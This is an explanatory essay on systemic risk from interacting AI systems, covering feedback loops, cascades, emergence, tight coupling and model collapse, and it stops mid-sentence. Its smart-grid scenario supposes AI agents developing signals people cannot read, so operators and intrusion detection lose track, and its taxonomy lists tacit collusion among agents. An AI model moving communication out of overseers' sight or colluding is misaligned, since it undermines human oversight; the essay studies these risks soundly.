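# Systemic Risk from Interacting AI Systems, Their Resources and Their Users

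## What is an AI ecosystem, and when is a risk systemic?

An artificial intelligence (AI) ecosystem consists of AI models, the resources they need, the people and organisations that build, use and regulate them, and the physical and social surroundings they act on. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, rather than just one of its parts, breaks down or suffers severe damage. Researchers connect the two ideas because the parts of an AI ecosystem affect one another, and some of these effects reinforce their own causes. These interactions can cause harm even when every model works as designed and nobody intends harm.

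A firm that sells access to a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own) can spend part of its revenue on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. It can use that compute to train a stronger model, which brings in more customers. If a rival that had planned another six months of testing sees its own customers leaving, it may buy more compute and release early, which puts the first firm under the same pressure. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) report in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the compute used in training grew on average four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024. That growth is consistent with this feedback loop but doesn't prove it, since investors can pay for compute before a model has earned anything.

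The ecosystem's resources include compute, data, energy and capital. Its components are models, the platforms that carry them (such as a search engine or a social network) and AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on their surroundings. The actors are developers, users, investors, states and "deployers", who use somebody else's model in a product or service. The surrounding environment consists of markets, institutions, infrastructure and nature. These categories overlap. A data centre is a resource for the developer and infrastructure for the town whose power grid it shares, and a state may be both a company's regulator and its best customer. The picture is still useful because it shows the whole loop between the two firms, which passes through revenue, chips, models and managers' anxiety, whereas an engineer who examines only the model sees one step of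 it.

### A term from banking

Economists developed the idea of systemic risk for banks. In *What Is Systemic Risk*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) gave what became a standard definition, "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system". The evidence for it, they added, is that most or all of the parts move together. They found that people meant different things by the term. Some meant a shock so big that it hits nearly everyone at once, such as a collapsing currency. Some meant a chain reaction, in which Bank A fails to repay Bank B, and B loses more than its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and so fails to repay Bank C. Others meant a common shock, in which one bank fails and depositors pull their money out of other banks that resemble it, so banks can fail together even if they owe one another nothing.

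A chain reaction of failures is the best-known form of systemic risk, but there is less evidence for it than its fame suggests. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. The federal deposit insurer paid every creditor in full. Congressional staff calculated that, without this protection, 27 banks would have lost more than their capital if Continental had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss. At ten cents, none would have. Kaufman and Scott concluded that trouble did spread between American banks, but almost only to banks with similar exposures to the same shock. Kaufman's earlier talk, *The Myth of Systemic Risk* (1999), went further and called systemic risk in banking a "scare term".

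Not everyone reads the history that way. Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, cites research on the Great Depression that attributes between a third and a half of bank failures to contagion and chains of illiquidity, along with a study that disagrees. He defines systemic risk as the risk that a shock sets off a chain of failures or significant losses, making capital more expensive or harder to get for the people who depend on banks. His example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly defaulted in 1998. Central bankers feared that its trading partners would all sell at once, pushing down prices and scaring off investors, whose flight would force more sales. Schwarcz argues that the fund was dangerous because of the size of its exposure to others, not because it was a hedge fund. He also explains that firms do not prevent this by themselves because each bears the whole cost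 of its own caution, while others get most of the benefit. The two AI firms above are in much the same position.

(A definition in terms of "cumulative losses" along a chain of institutions often circulates under Schwarcz's name, for instance in Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The wording is Kaufman's. Schwarcz quotes it as one of several definitions that do not agree with each other.)

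Even in finance, systemic risk is hard to define. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls Kaufman and Scott's definition probably the best so far, but questions whether anyone can tell precisely what counts as a "breakdown". It is unclear, for example, whether the run on Northern Rock, a British bank, was one. Defining the term is harder still when the system is a society. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines systemic risk by its scale, calling a risk systemic if a misbehaving system can harm a large part of society. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) define it by its cause, using the word for harms that emerge as AI becomes part of social and economic systems. These include mass unemployment and people's growing dependence on machines, which can happen without any breakdown. Hacker and colleagues propose assessing four things together: the scale of the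 damage, whether it exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it is irreversible, and whether the system is so interconnected that nobody can contain or fully predict it.

That last list is the most usable of the three, but it gives no threshold. Banking supervisors can estimate from a bank's capital how large a loss it would absorb. The AI equivalent of capital might be a second supplier, or staff who still know how to do the work by hand, but there is no agreed way to add these up.

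### Emergence, feedback, coupling and cascade

Kolt and colleagues take their vocabulary from complexity theory, which studies systems of many interacting parts. They start from the economist Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system as one whose overall behavior is far from trivial to infer, even for someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. Simon's claim is only that the inference is difficult in practice.

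A property is emergent when the whole has it but none of the parts does. For example, ice is hard and slippery, although no single water molecule is. An emergent harm likewise arises from interactions between parts, so testing each part alone cannot find it.

Feedback occurs when the effects of a change act back on the thing that changed. Reinforcing feedback enlarges the change. For example, if an algorithm predicts that house prices will rise and buyers bid more as a result, prices rise, and the algorithm learns from the new prices. Damping feedback shrinks the change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off in a warm room. Real systems usually contain both (high prices also deter buyers), so a reinforcing loop does not necessarily cause runaway change. That depends on whether each pass around the loop produces a bigger change than the one before.

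Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one part affects another. Kaufman and Scott quote a governor of the Bank of England who compared banks to mountaineers on one rope, because if one falls, others go with him. Climbers also rope together so that the group can hold someone who makes a small slip. Similarly, many of the links that spread large failures also absorb small ones, so removing them takes away that protection.

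A cascade is a failure that spreads from part to part through such links. A power cut can take down an internet connection, and the lost connection can cause further power cuts. Kolt and colleagues expect something similar where many services rely on one foundation model (a large model that other developers adapt to their own purposes), because a small defect in that model can spread to all of them. They also think AI systems in closed settings with few connections probably pose less severe risks. Whether a model is a systemic concern may therefore depend on where it is used.

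### Accident, misuse and structure

When an AI system causes harm, people tend to ask whether it malfunctioned or whether somebody misused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both questions cover only the last step in a longer causal chain. They defined an accident as harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road, and misuse as unethical, often malicious use, such as a faked video meant to disrupt politics. To these they added a structural perspective, the study of how a technology changes the circumstances and incentives under which people make decisions, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology.

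Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway system before the First World War. Because timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to bring about a war that came largely from defensive decisions, even though the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. They also draw a comparison with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set off the slide. A cause is structural if the risk would not have been much lower had one person behaved better.

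Their main AI case fits that test poorly. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Despite that pressure, the engineers made a decision, and a different one might well have saved a life.

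*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, handles such cases by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a separate category. On that view the crash was partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is "structural". Clarke later doubted whether the term was worth using, since harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from a mixture. In the discussion of Krueger's *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That would describe the Uber crash poorly, because incentives can explain a negligent decision without excusing it.

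Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, builds on Clarke's distinctions to sort structural risks into three classes. One class is prior social causes, and his example is software developers' habit of publishing their work for anyone to use. The habit long predates today's AI and has done a great deal of good. But when developers publish a powerful model, others can remove its safeguards with a little further training. Kilian regards openness as a matter of degree and does not want to abolish it.

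Another class consists of prior technical causes, where the AI system comes first and society changes in response. His example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which he links to political polarisation and extremism. Much of that passage rests on what is "widely believed", so it works better as an example of the class than as evidence of the effect.

The remaining class is harmful feedback loops. Companies cut corners on safety to stay ahead, states invest in AI for national security, the public money intensifies the commercial race, and the race gives other states a reason to invest. Kilian gives loops their own class because he thinks they can be the main drivers of catastrophic risk. He concedes that the scheme has a chicken-and-egg problem, and his own examples illustrate it. A social media algorithm learns from choices that its recommendations have influenced,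 which is a loop. The classes are more useful for deciding where to intervene first than for sorting risks.

### Is "ecosystem" the right word?

The word "ecosystem" comes from biology, and some researchers also use biology's methods. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Most writers borrow only the habit of studying how things relate to one another, as a biologist would to find out why a lake has died.

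Unlike a lake, which nobody designed, AI systems have owners who chose how to build them, signed contracts to connect them and can usually switch them off. Describing a price war between a handful of companies as the dynamics of an ecosystem makes their decisions look like natural events, and it may lead regulators to overlook the simplest remedy, which is to tell an identifiable company to stop.

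Owners can also have limited control over their AI systems. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to copy, it can do little to recall a dangerous version, as Kilian points out. A company that can switch off its own model may still hesitate if hospitals and banks rely on it. Nobody owns the ecosystem as a whole, though every part may have an owner. The ecosystem analogy is therefore useful for deciding where to look, but wrong if it is taken to mean that nobody is in charge.

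An AI ecosystem also includes the natural environment. Data centres use electricity and water, but *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, attributes those risks less to this direct consumption than to the effects of building AI into social, economic and physical infrastructure.

The table sets out the main loops. Researchers have documented some much better than others, and the candidate remedies have not been proven to work.

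| Loop | What drives what | What could damp it |
|---|---|---|
| Money and rivalry | Revenue buys compute, compute trains stronger models, and these earn more revenue; rivals follow | Scarce chips or power, disappointing returns, rules that bind all rivals |
| Training data | Models' output enters public collections of data, and later models learn from it, errors included | Fresh human data; filtering, where detection works |
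| Users and platforms | Recommendations influence choices, and the choices shape the next recommendations | More varied recommendations; users who look elsewhere |
| Shared suppliers | Cheap reuse draws services to the same models and clouds, whose growing income pays for better and cheaper offers | Second suppliers; the ability to work without the service |
| Prices and trading | Algorithms' predictions move prices, and the new prices feed the next predictions | Trading halts; traders who rely on other information |
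| AI agents | One agent's output becomes another's input and may return to the first | Limits on speed and permissions; human checks |
| Energy and nature | Demand from AI leads firms to build more power supply, which makes room for more AI | Dear electricity, scarce water, local limits on building |
| Military competition | One state's use of AI feeds a rival's distrust, and the rival adopts AI faster | Treaties, verification, direct lines of communication |

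## How can parts that are each safe add up to an unsafe whole?

When engineers test one part of a system, they choose its inputs. Once they connect it to other parts, those parts supply its inputs, some of which depend on what the part itself did a moment earlier. A part can pass every test and still contribute to a disaster because nobody tested it with the inputs it later received. Three highly simplified calculations, with invented numbers, show how.

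### Going round a loop

Suppose a disturbance travels round a feedback loop and returns multiplied by g, the loop gain. A disturbance of size 1 returns as g, then as g², then as g³. The total is 1 + g + g² + g³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is between 0 and 1. This total is twice the original disturbance when g is 0.5, ten times when g is 0.9, and twenty times when g is 0.95. When g is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something limits it, such as traders running out of money or a generator reaching full output.

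Suppose three components form a ring, and each passes on what it receives plus 10%. A tester who examines one of them finds a 10% overshoot, which may be well within tolerance. But the gain of the whole ring is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33, so after ten trips the disturbance is more than 17 times its original size. If one component passed on only 70% of what it received and the other two stayed the same, the gain would fall to about 0.85. The disturbance would then shrink with each trip, and its sum over all trips would level off at about six and a half times the original.

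Testing each feedback loop separately can miss an instability that appears only when the loops run together. Suppose a disturbance can return to its source by two routes, each of which multiplies it by 0.6. If only one route is open, the original disturbance and all its returns add up to 2.5 times the original. When both are open, each pass brings back 1.2 times the previous disturbance, so it grows without limit.

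In this model, the gain stays the same however large the disturbance becomes, whereas real components often respond differently to small and large ones. The model also leaves out how long each trip takes. A gain of 1.33 is an emergency if each trip takes a second, but leaves time to react if each trip involves building a data centre.

### Passing failures on

Suppose that four other parts depend on each part of a system, and that each of the four has a 20% chance of failing when the part it depends on fails. One failure then causes 0.8 further failures on average, those cause 0.64 more, and so on. The cascade's total is the same sum as before, 1/(1 − 0.8), or five failures including the first. If the chance is 30%, each failure causes 1.2 more on average, and the cascade can keep growing.

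Even when each dependent has a 30% chance of failing, about 60% of first failures die out by luck. The other 40% set off a cascade that never ends in a network without limit. Cascade sizes also vary widely at 20%, where the average is five failures. In 41% of cases none of the four dependents fails, and a few much larger cascades raise the average to five. A long record of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that a large one cannot happen.

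If each part has three dependents instead of four, and each dependent still has a 30% chance of failing when that part fails, each failure causes only 0.9 further failures on average, and the cascade ends after an average of ten failures. The parts are the same as in the runaway case, so testing any one of them would give the same 30%.

The model leaves out repairs and the help that connected parts can give each other. Each part in the model also depends on only one other, whereas a real part may survive losing one supplier but not two.

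### Correcting too late

Damping feedback can cause trouble too, if it arrives late. Suppose several agents try to hold a quantity at its target, and call the deviation from that target at step t x(t). Together they correct a share a of the deviation, but they act on a measurement that is one step old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − a·x(t−1)

We can solve this by assuming that each step multiplies the deviation by the same number λ, which gives λ² − λ + a = 0. If a is at most 1/4, the deviation fades smoothly. If a is above 1/4, the solutions are complex numbers, so the deviation swings from one side of the target to the other. Each step multiplies the size of the swings by √a. The swings shrink if a is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

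If each agent corrects 6% of the deviation, a single agent reduces it smoothly. Ten agents together correct 60% (a = 0.6), and twenty correct 120% (a = 1.2). In the table, both groups start with a deviation of 100 that they have not yet detected.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents | 100 | 100 | 40 | −20 | −44 | −32 | −6 | 14 | 17 | 9 |
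| Twenty agents | 100 | 100 | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 | 129 | −101 | −255 |

Adding the seventeenth agent causes growing swings, although it is identical to the first. With up-to-date measurements, twenty agents would take the deviation from 100 to −20 and then to 4, and it would soon vanish. With measurements two steps old, the limit for a falls from 1 to about 0.62, and eleven agents are enough to cause growing swings.

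These agents all act at the same time and never learn. If they acted at different times, they might smooth out one another's corrections, and an agent that noticed the swings might correct less. The model also leaves out random shocks, which would keep even the ten agents from settling completely.

### Fromm's types of emergence

In *Types and Forms of Emergence* (2005), the computer scientist Jochen Fromm sorted emergent effects into four types by their feedback. Paul Darius and two colleagues at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, used his scheme in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* to work out which kinds of emergence could make groups of AI agents dangerous.

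Type I has no feedback from the whole to the parts. A mechanical watch tells the time although no single gear does, and its maker can specify and test each gear in advance. Waves on water are also Type I, since they come from passive molecules pushing one another. Darius and colleagues go a little too far when they set this type aside on the grounds that AI agents are neither fixed gears nor passive molecules. Fromm also places simple domino effects in Type I, and the power-grid scenario that Darius and colleagues describe ends in a cascade.

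In Type II, the behaviour of the group influences its members. Fish form a shoal, and the shoal then affects where each fish swims. Fromm calls this "weak" emergence, following the philosopher Mark Bedau, who defines it as behaviour that can be derived from the rules for the parts, but only by simulation. Fromm divides the type into a stable form with damping feedback, such as supply and demand, and an unstable form with reinforcing feedback, such as a fad. Darius and colleagues instead say that a system is usually stable if it has both kinds of feedback and unstable if it has only one.

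The group of ten delayed agents settles, while the group of twenty produces growing swings. Neither rule predicts both results. By Fromm's version, both groups should be stable because their feedback is purely damping, and by the Berlin version, both should be unstable. The kind of feedback is a useful clue, but its strength and delay also matter.

Type III has many feedback loops at once, often with agents that learn. Fromm's example is a stock market, where imitation inflates a bubble and doubts about the price eventually deflate it. He regards such systems as chaotic or unpredictable. Type IV covers the appearance of entirely new systems, such as life or culture, which he considers unpredictable even in principle. Darius and colleagues leave out Type IV because they know of no group of AI agents that shows it.

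### A taxonomy of seventeen risks

From published research and two scenarios of their own, Darius and colleagues collected seventeen risks and sorted them into seven categories.

| Category | Risks it contains |
|---|---|
| Communication | Agents exchange too little information; they overreact to changes in one another's behaviour; they develop signals nobody can control |
| Start-up | Early mistakes spread and become permanent |
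| Limit (where the system ends up after a long time) | Agents degrade by training on one another's output; closely linked agents amplify errors; agents herd; each adapts sensibly to a bad pattern and so strengthens it |
| Exit | Agents that distrust the system leave it, and it collapses |
| Coalition-building | Echo chambers; a small group steers the rest; tacit collusion |
| Resource management | Agents waste or exhaust a shared resource; they allocate it unfairly |
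| Complexification | The system evolves unpredictably; safe agents form an unsafe system; several harmful patterns alternate chaotically |

The table works better as a checklist than as a classification. Some categories depend on when a risk appears and others on how agents interact, so the same event can belong to two. For example, pricing algorithms that settle into permanently high prices have both formed a coalition and reached a bad end state. Darius and colleagues say it is unclear how much more coherent such a taxonomy could become, and leave prevention to later research.

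### The smart-grid scenario

A smart grid is an electricity network that uses sensors and software to match supply and demand. Darius and colleagues imagine one with AI agents at every level. In each home, an agent decides when to run the washing machine and when to sell rooftop solar power. A "virtual power plant" bundles many homes and bids for them on the market. Other agents forecast demand, relieve overloaded lines and trade power across borders. Human operators in control centres still do much of the grid-level work that agents do in this scenario.

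The trouble can start in the market when a favourable weather forecast leads trading agents to buy. Others follow the rising price, and news of the rise attracts more buyers until a power station fails or traders take their profits. Meanwhile, pricing agents may learn to match one another's increases. Darius and colleagues expect these two loops to strengthen each other, as the two routes with a gain of 0.6 did. But they don't estimate the gains, so we can't tell from the scenario whether the combination would run away or only make prices more volatile. They then add agents that bet against the crowd, which dampen the swings, and agents that fake the start of a trend to profit from their imitators. They argue that this mixture could produce repeated bubbles.

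The longer chain runs through communication:

1. Agents balance supply and demand locally, without a central plan, and keep learning as they do so.
2. Each agent sees only part of the grid, so the agents learn to send one another signals. These are short and efficient, but people cannot read them.
3. The signals keep changing, so operators lose track of what normal traffic looks like. Software that searches for intruders begins to miss them.
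4. The agents coordinate well in familiar conditions but badly in new ones. A fault, or an attacker who has learned the signals, disrupts them.
5. Cooperation breaks down, and with it some of the grid's protection.
6. Failures spread between the power network and the communications network that controls it, causing a blackout. Repairs take longer because nobody can find the cause.

Darius and colleagues constructed this chain from recent research and did not observe it. Real events support only parts of it. In Italy in 2003, a power failure spread into the communications network, which made the blackout worse, and in 2015 a cyberattack in Ukraine cut off power to about 225,000 households. Neither case, as they describe it, involved AI agents with a language of their own. For the second step, they cite research in which agents learned when to communicate and sent 30 to 40% fewer messages while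 the voltage stayed stable. This explains why an operator might want such agents, but it does not show that their signals would become unreadable in a working grid. They also note that designers have often given agents fixed protocols instead. If an operator required a fixed protocol, the chain would stop at the second step.

In Darius and colleagues' other scenario, which concerns welfare, one agency's agent wrongly marks an applicant as high-risk, and other agencies' agents adopt the label. The applicant faces more checks and applies for less help, which the system may record as falling need, so the budget shrinks. Darius and colleagues call this analysis prospective and know of no welfare office that uses such interacting agents. They draw on actual scandals, including Robodebt in Australia, which a Royal Commission called neither fair nor legal. Robodebt shows how much harm an automated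 programme can do, but it is poor evidence that safe parts can add up to an unsafe whole, because the programme was itself defective.

### Does "emergence" only name ignorance?

A sceptic could say that people call a harm emergent when they failed to foresee it, and that someone who properly understood the parts would not need the word. Fromm invites this criticism by describing emergence as an effect whose cause is "not immediately visible or apparent", because what is apparent can differ between observers. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) acknowledges that its classification depends on dynamics inside the robots, which are often hidden from observers.

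But the same paper also offers a criterion based on how the robots are connected. In Type I, a robot's next change depends on its own state and on outside commands. In Type II, it also depends on the states of the other robots. This difference doesn't depend on anyone being surprised, so it remains after somebody has understood it.

In the three calculations, testing each part alone can reveal the 10% overshoot, the 30% chance of failure and the 6% correction, but not that three components form a ring, that each part has four dependents, or that twenty agents share one old measurement. Anyone with both kinds of information can work out what will happen. The sceptic is therefore right that nothing mysterious is going on, but wrong that better tests of the parts would have been enough.

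Such tests can sometimes give a guarantee. If every component in a single ring passes on less than it receives, the loop gain is below 1 whatever their order. In a mixed loop, however, one component may turn a weather forecast into orders and the next may turn orders into a price. The first component's input and output are in different units, so we can't compare them to check whether it passes on less than it receives. The units cancel only over the complete loop, which leaves a plain number.

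Darius and colleagues cite experiments in which Erisken and colleagues could not predict how a group of language models would behave from a linear combination of their individual results. This rules out a simple weighted average, but not other methods of prediction. A loop gain, for example, is a product of the individual gains, so an average would not reveal it. Darius and colleagues also cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who says that safe components can combine unsafely because they interact in a way nobody expected, or because one of them does something unexpected through a known connection. A better map of the connections helps with the first problem, and testing a wider range of inputs helps with the second.

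The sceptic's argument is weakest when the agents learn. An agent that corrects 6% today may correct 9% next month because of what the other agents did, so a measurement made before deployment goes out of date. Better information at the start would help, but somebody would also have to keep measuring the agents after deployment.

Parts and configuration both matter. In the ring of three components, changing a single part was enough to stop the growth. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) therefore goes too far in calling emergent harm "a property of configuration, not of parts". Its example of a curriculum with long chains of required courses, where one missed course can delay everything after it, is a good illustration of why configuration matters. The paper also calls linear models of cause and effect "categorically inappropriate" for complex systems, but a linear equation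 produced the growing swings above.

### Tight coupling as a design choice

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, a 2019 post on a philosophy of social science blog). These technologies are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable part of the system, even if they are rare.

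Perrow was mostly thinking of several small failures that combine. The engineer Nancy Leveson goes further and argues that an accident can happen when no component has failed, which is closer to how safe parts can form an unsafe whole. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of how well a model tells two classes apart, applies her approach to AI. Engineers using this approach look for hazards, which are states of the whole system that come before an accident. They redesign the system so that it cannot enter those states, or add controls that bring it back out of them, without having to foresee every route to the accident.

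In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, the addition of spare parts and safety devices. They agree that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace dangerous materials, remove needless complexity or loosen the coupling between parts. They can also prepare for accidents without predicting every cause, as they do when they provide lifeboats on ships.

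Other researchers began with organisations that seemed likely to fail but had not, including aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. *Organizing for Reliability* credits a culture in which people stay alert to what they might be missing. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems were safe largely because they were loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits the handovers between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Carriers in peacetime can delay landings in bad weather. In war they lose much of that slack, so the same organisation may become more tightly coupled when its goals change.

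Perrow and his critics agree that coupling can change. He writes that air traffic was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible, and that systems can become looser by design. They disagree about what to do with systems whose failure would be catastrophic. Perrow thought that people should not build them if they are complex and tightly coupled, whereas Dulac and colleagues want to weigh the risk against the benefits. Dulac and colleagues believe that a simpler, looser design can usually achieve the same basic goals, but that people choose tight coupling because it is often more efficient.

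Some coupling is physical and hard to remove. A disturbance in Atlanta can show up in the frequency of the power supply in Albany, New York (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). A grid operator could limit how fast AI agents trade and how much load they switch at once, but the agents would still share that frequency.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies Perrow's theory to AI risks that arise through feedback and cascades. It recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that examines how a whole system is controlled and where that control could become unsafe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular deployment must describe the interactions that matter there, so calling the system complex is not enough. It also observes that divided responsibility can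 provide useful checks if each party has a clear role and the power to intervene.

Someone also has to be able to choose the looser design. An aviation authority can impose a minimum distance on every aircraft in its airspace. But in the imagined smart grid, the households, traders and network companies each choose their own agents, and a trader who slows down alone may lose money to those who do not. Cutting connections can also do damage. Darius and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents that could not communicate had to pass through the same narrow opening and often blocked each other.

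## What happens when AI output becomes training data?

Developers train language models mostly on text from the web. People wrote nearly all of that text until late 2022, but they now also publish text written by language models, so developers who collect new pages also collect some of the output of earlier models, including its mistakes. Kolt and colleagues point out that AI output may also enter training data less visibly, when people paid to label the data hand the work to an AI model. Researchers call model-generated data "synthetic" and the damage it can do over successive models "model collapse".

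### Fit, sample, fit again

In the simplest version of the loop, a developer fits a model to real data, draws samples from the model, fits a second model to those samples alone, and repeats. If the data are numbers that follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, fitting the model means estimating the curve's mean (its centre) and variance (a measure of its spread) from n data points.

The sample's own mean sits in the middle of the sample, so the points lie closer to it on average than to the true mean. The standard "maximum-likelihood" estimate of the variance averages the squared distances from the sample mean, and therefore comes out slightly too small. On average it is 1 − 1/n times the true variance, a familiar result that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, recover for the first step of their own model. The second model starts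 from the smaller variance and loses the same fraction again:

expected variance after t generations = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, each generation loses 1%, and about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations.

A typical run keeps less variance than this average. Half of all runs keep less than about 13%, and a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the average variance stays constant. But a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves only 99%, so random errors alone still reduce the variance of a typical run to about 36% after 100 generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance eventually falls to zero with probability 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues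 that the single run is what matters in practice, because developers can't afford to train many sequences of models and average them.

Rare events disappear first. An event with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, and it cannot reappear in later generations. In a collection of text, the rare event might be an obscure fact or an expression from a minority dialect.

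### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues circulated their work in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in July 2024. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They attribute both to three kinds of error that build up over generations of models: samples are finite, a model may be too simple for the data, and training may not find the best version of the model.

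For their main test, they fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and had the model predict the next 64 after each block. The predictions formed a synthetic dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They repeated this for several generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

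They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. Fine-tuning on the real data had lowered it from 115 to 34. Training on generated data without any of the original text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The later models mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some sequences that it would never have produced.

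The experiment shows that the loop can damage a real language model, but two choices limit how far the result applies to the industry. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model for each generation instead of training one from scratch. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so the sampling itself removed unusual text before any model learned from it.

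### Adding data instead of replacing them

Web data remains available after a model is trained on it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared two ways of building each new training set. One replaced all earlier data with new synthetic data, while the other added the new synthetic data to the original data and the output of all earlier generations.

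The researchers trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on short children's stories. When new synthetic data replaced the old data, the error on test stories rose with each generation, and it rose faster when the models sampled more conservatively. When the new data was added to the old, the error stayed level or fell. Because accumulation also gave the models more data, the researchers ran a control in which entirely synthetic datasets grew just as fast. Those models still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement. Results were similar over eight generations for a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, with a roughly constant error when data accumulated.

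The difference between replacing and accumulating data can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose each model learns a linear relationship between inputs and outputs, and each generation introduces a new random error with an average squared size of 1. If new data replaces the old, each model inherits the previous error in full (a loop gain of 1) and adds its own, so the average squared error grows by 1 every generation. If data accumulates, generation i supplies only 1/i of the data, which scales its error by 1/i and its squared error by 1/i². The total average squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

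| Generation | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Replace them with ever larger synthetic sets | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Add to the old data | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses seemed to vanish from its pictures. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, with a different model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even though data accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories used in the language test, so its "real" data were already synthetic. That makes it a fair test of whether errors build up, but it can't show what happens to the variety of human writing.

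### What counts as collapse?

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions across 28 papers. Three concern a rise in average error, whether of any size, catastrophic or without limit. Four concern the shape of the data: less variety, lost rare cases, blurred or missing categories, and invented examples that the real data would never contain. The last concerns scaling laws, the regular relationships between the amount of training data and a model's performance.

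Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. In an experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the result as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long collapse would take. In a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in the last sample, the time until only one outcome is left grows with the number of data points. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed collapse. This estimate applies only to total collapse; in the same model, an item that appears about once in a dataset can vanish in a single generation.

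Their forecast is that average error won't rise catastrophically, that models will lose some rare data and that scaling laws may change. They think the loss of diversity deserves more attention than it gets, since minority groups may bear much of the harm. (Schaeffer and his colleague Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the two papers are not independent assessments.)

### How much real data is enough?

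Many proposed remedies depend on telling real data from synthetic data, which is often impossible on the web. Turgeman and Tirer drop that assumption. In each round of their model, a developer adds a batch that mixes real data with samples from the current model, then fits a Gaussian to everything collected so far without knowing which points are which. They prove that the estimates converge on the truth exactly when this sum grows without limit:

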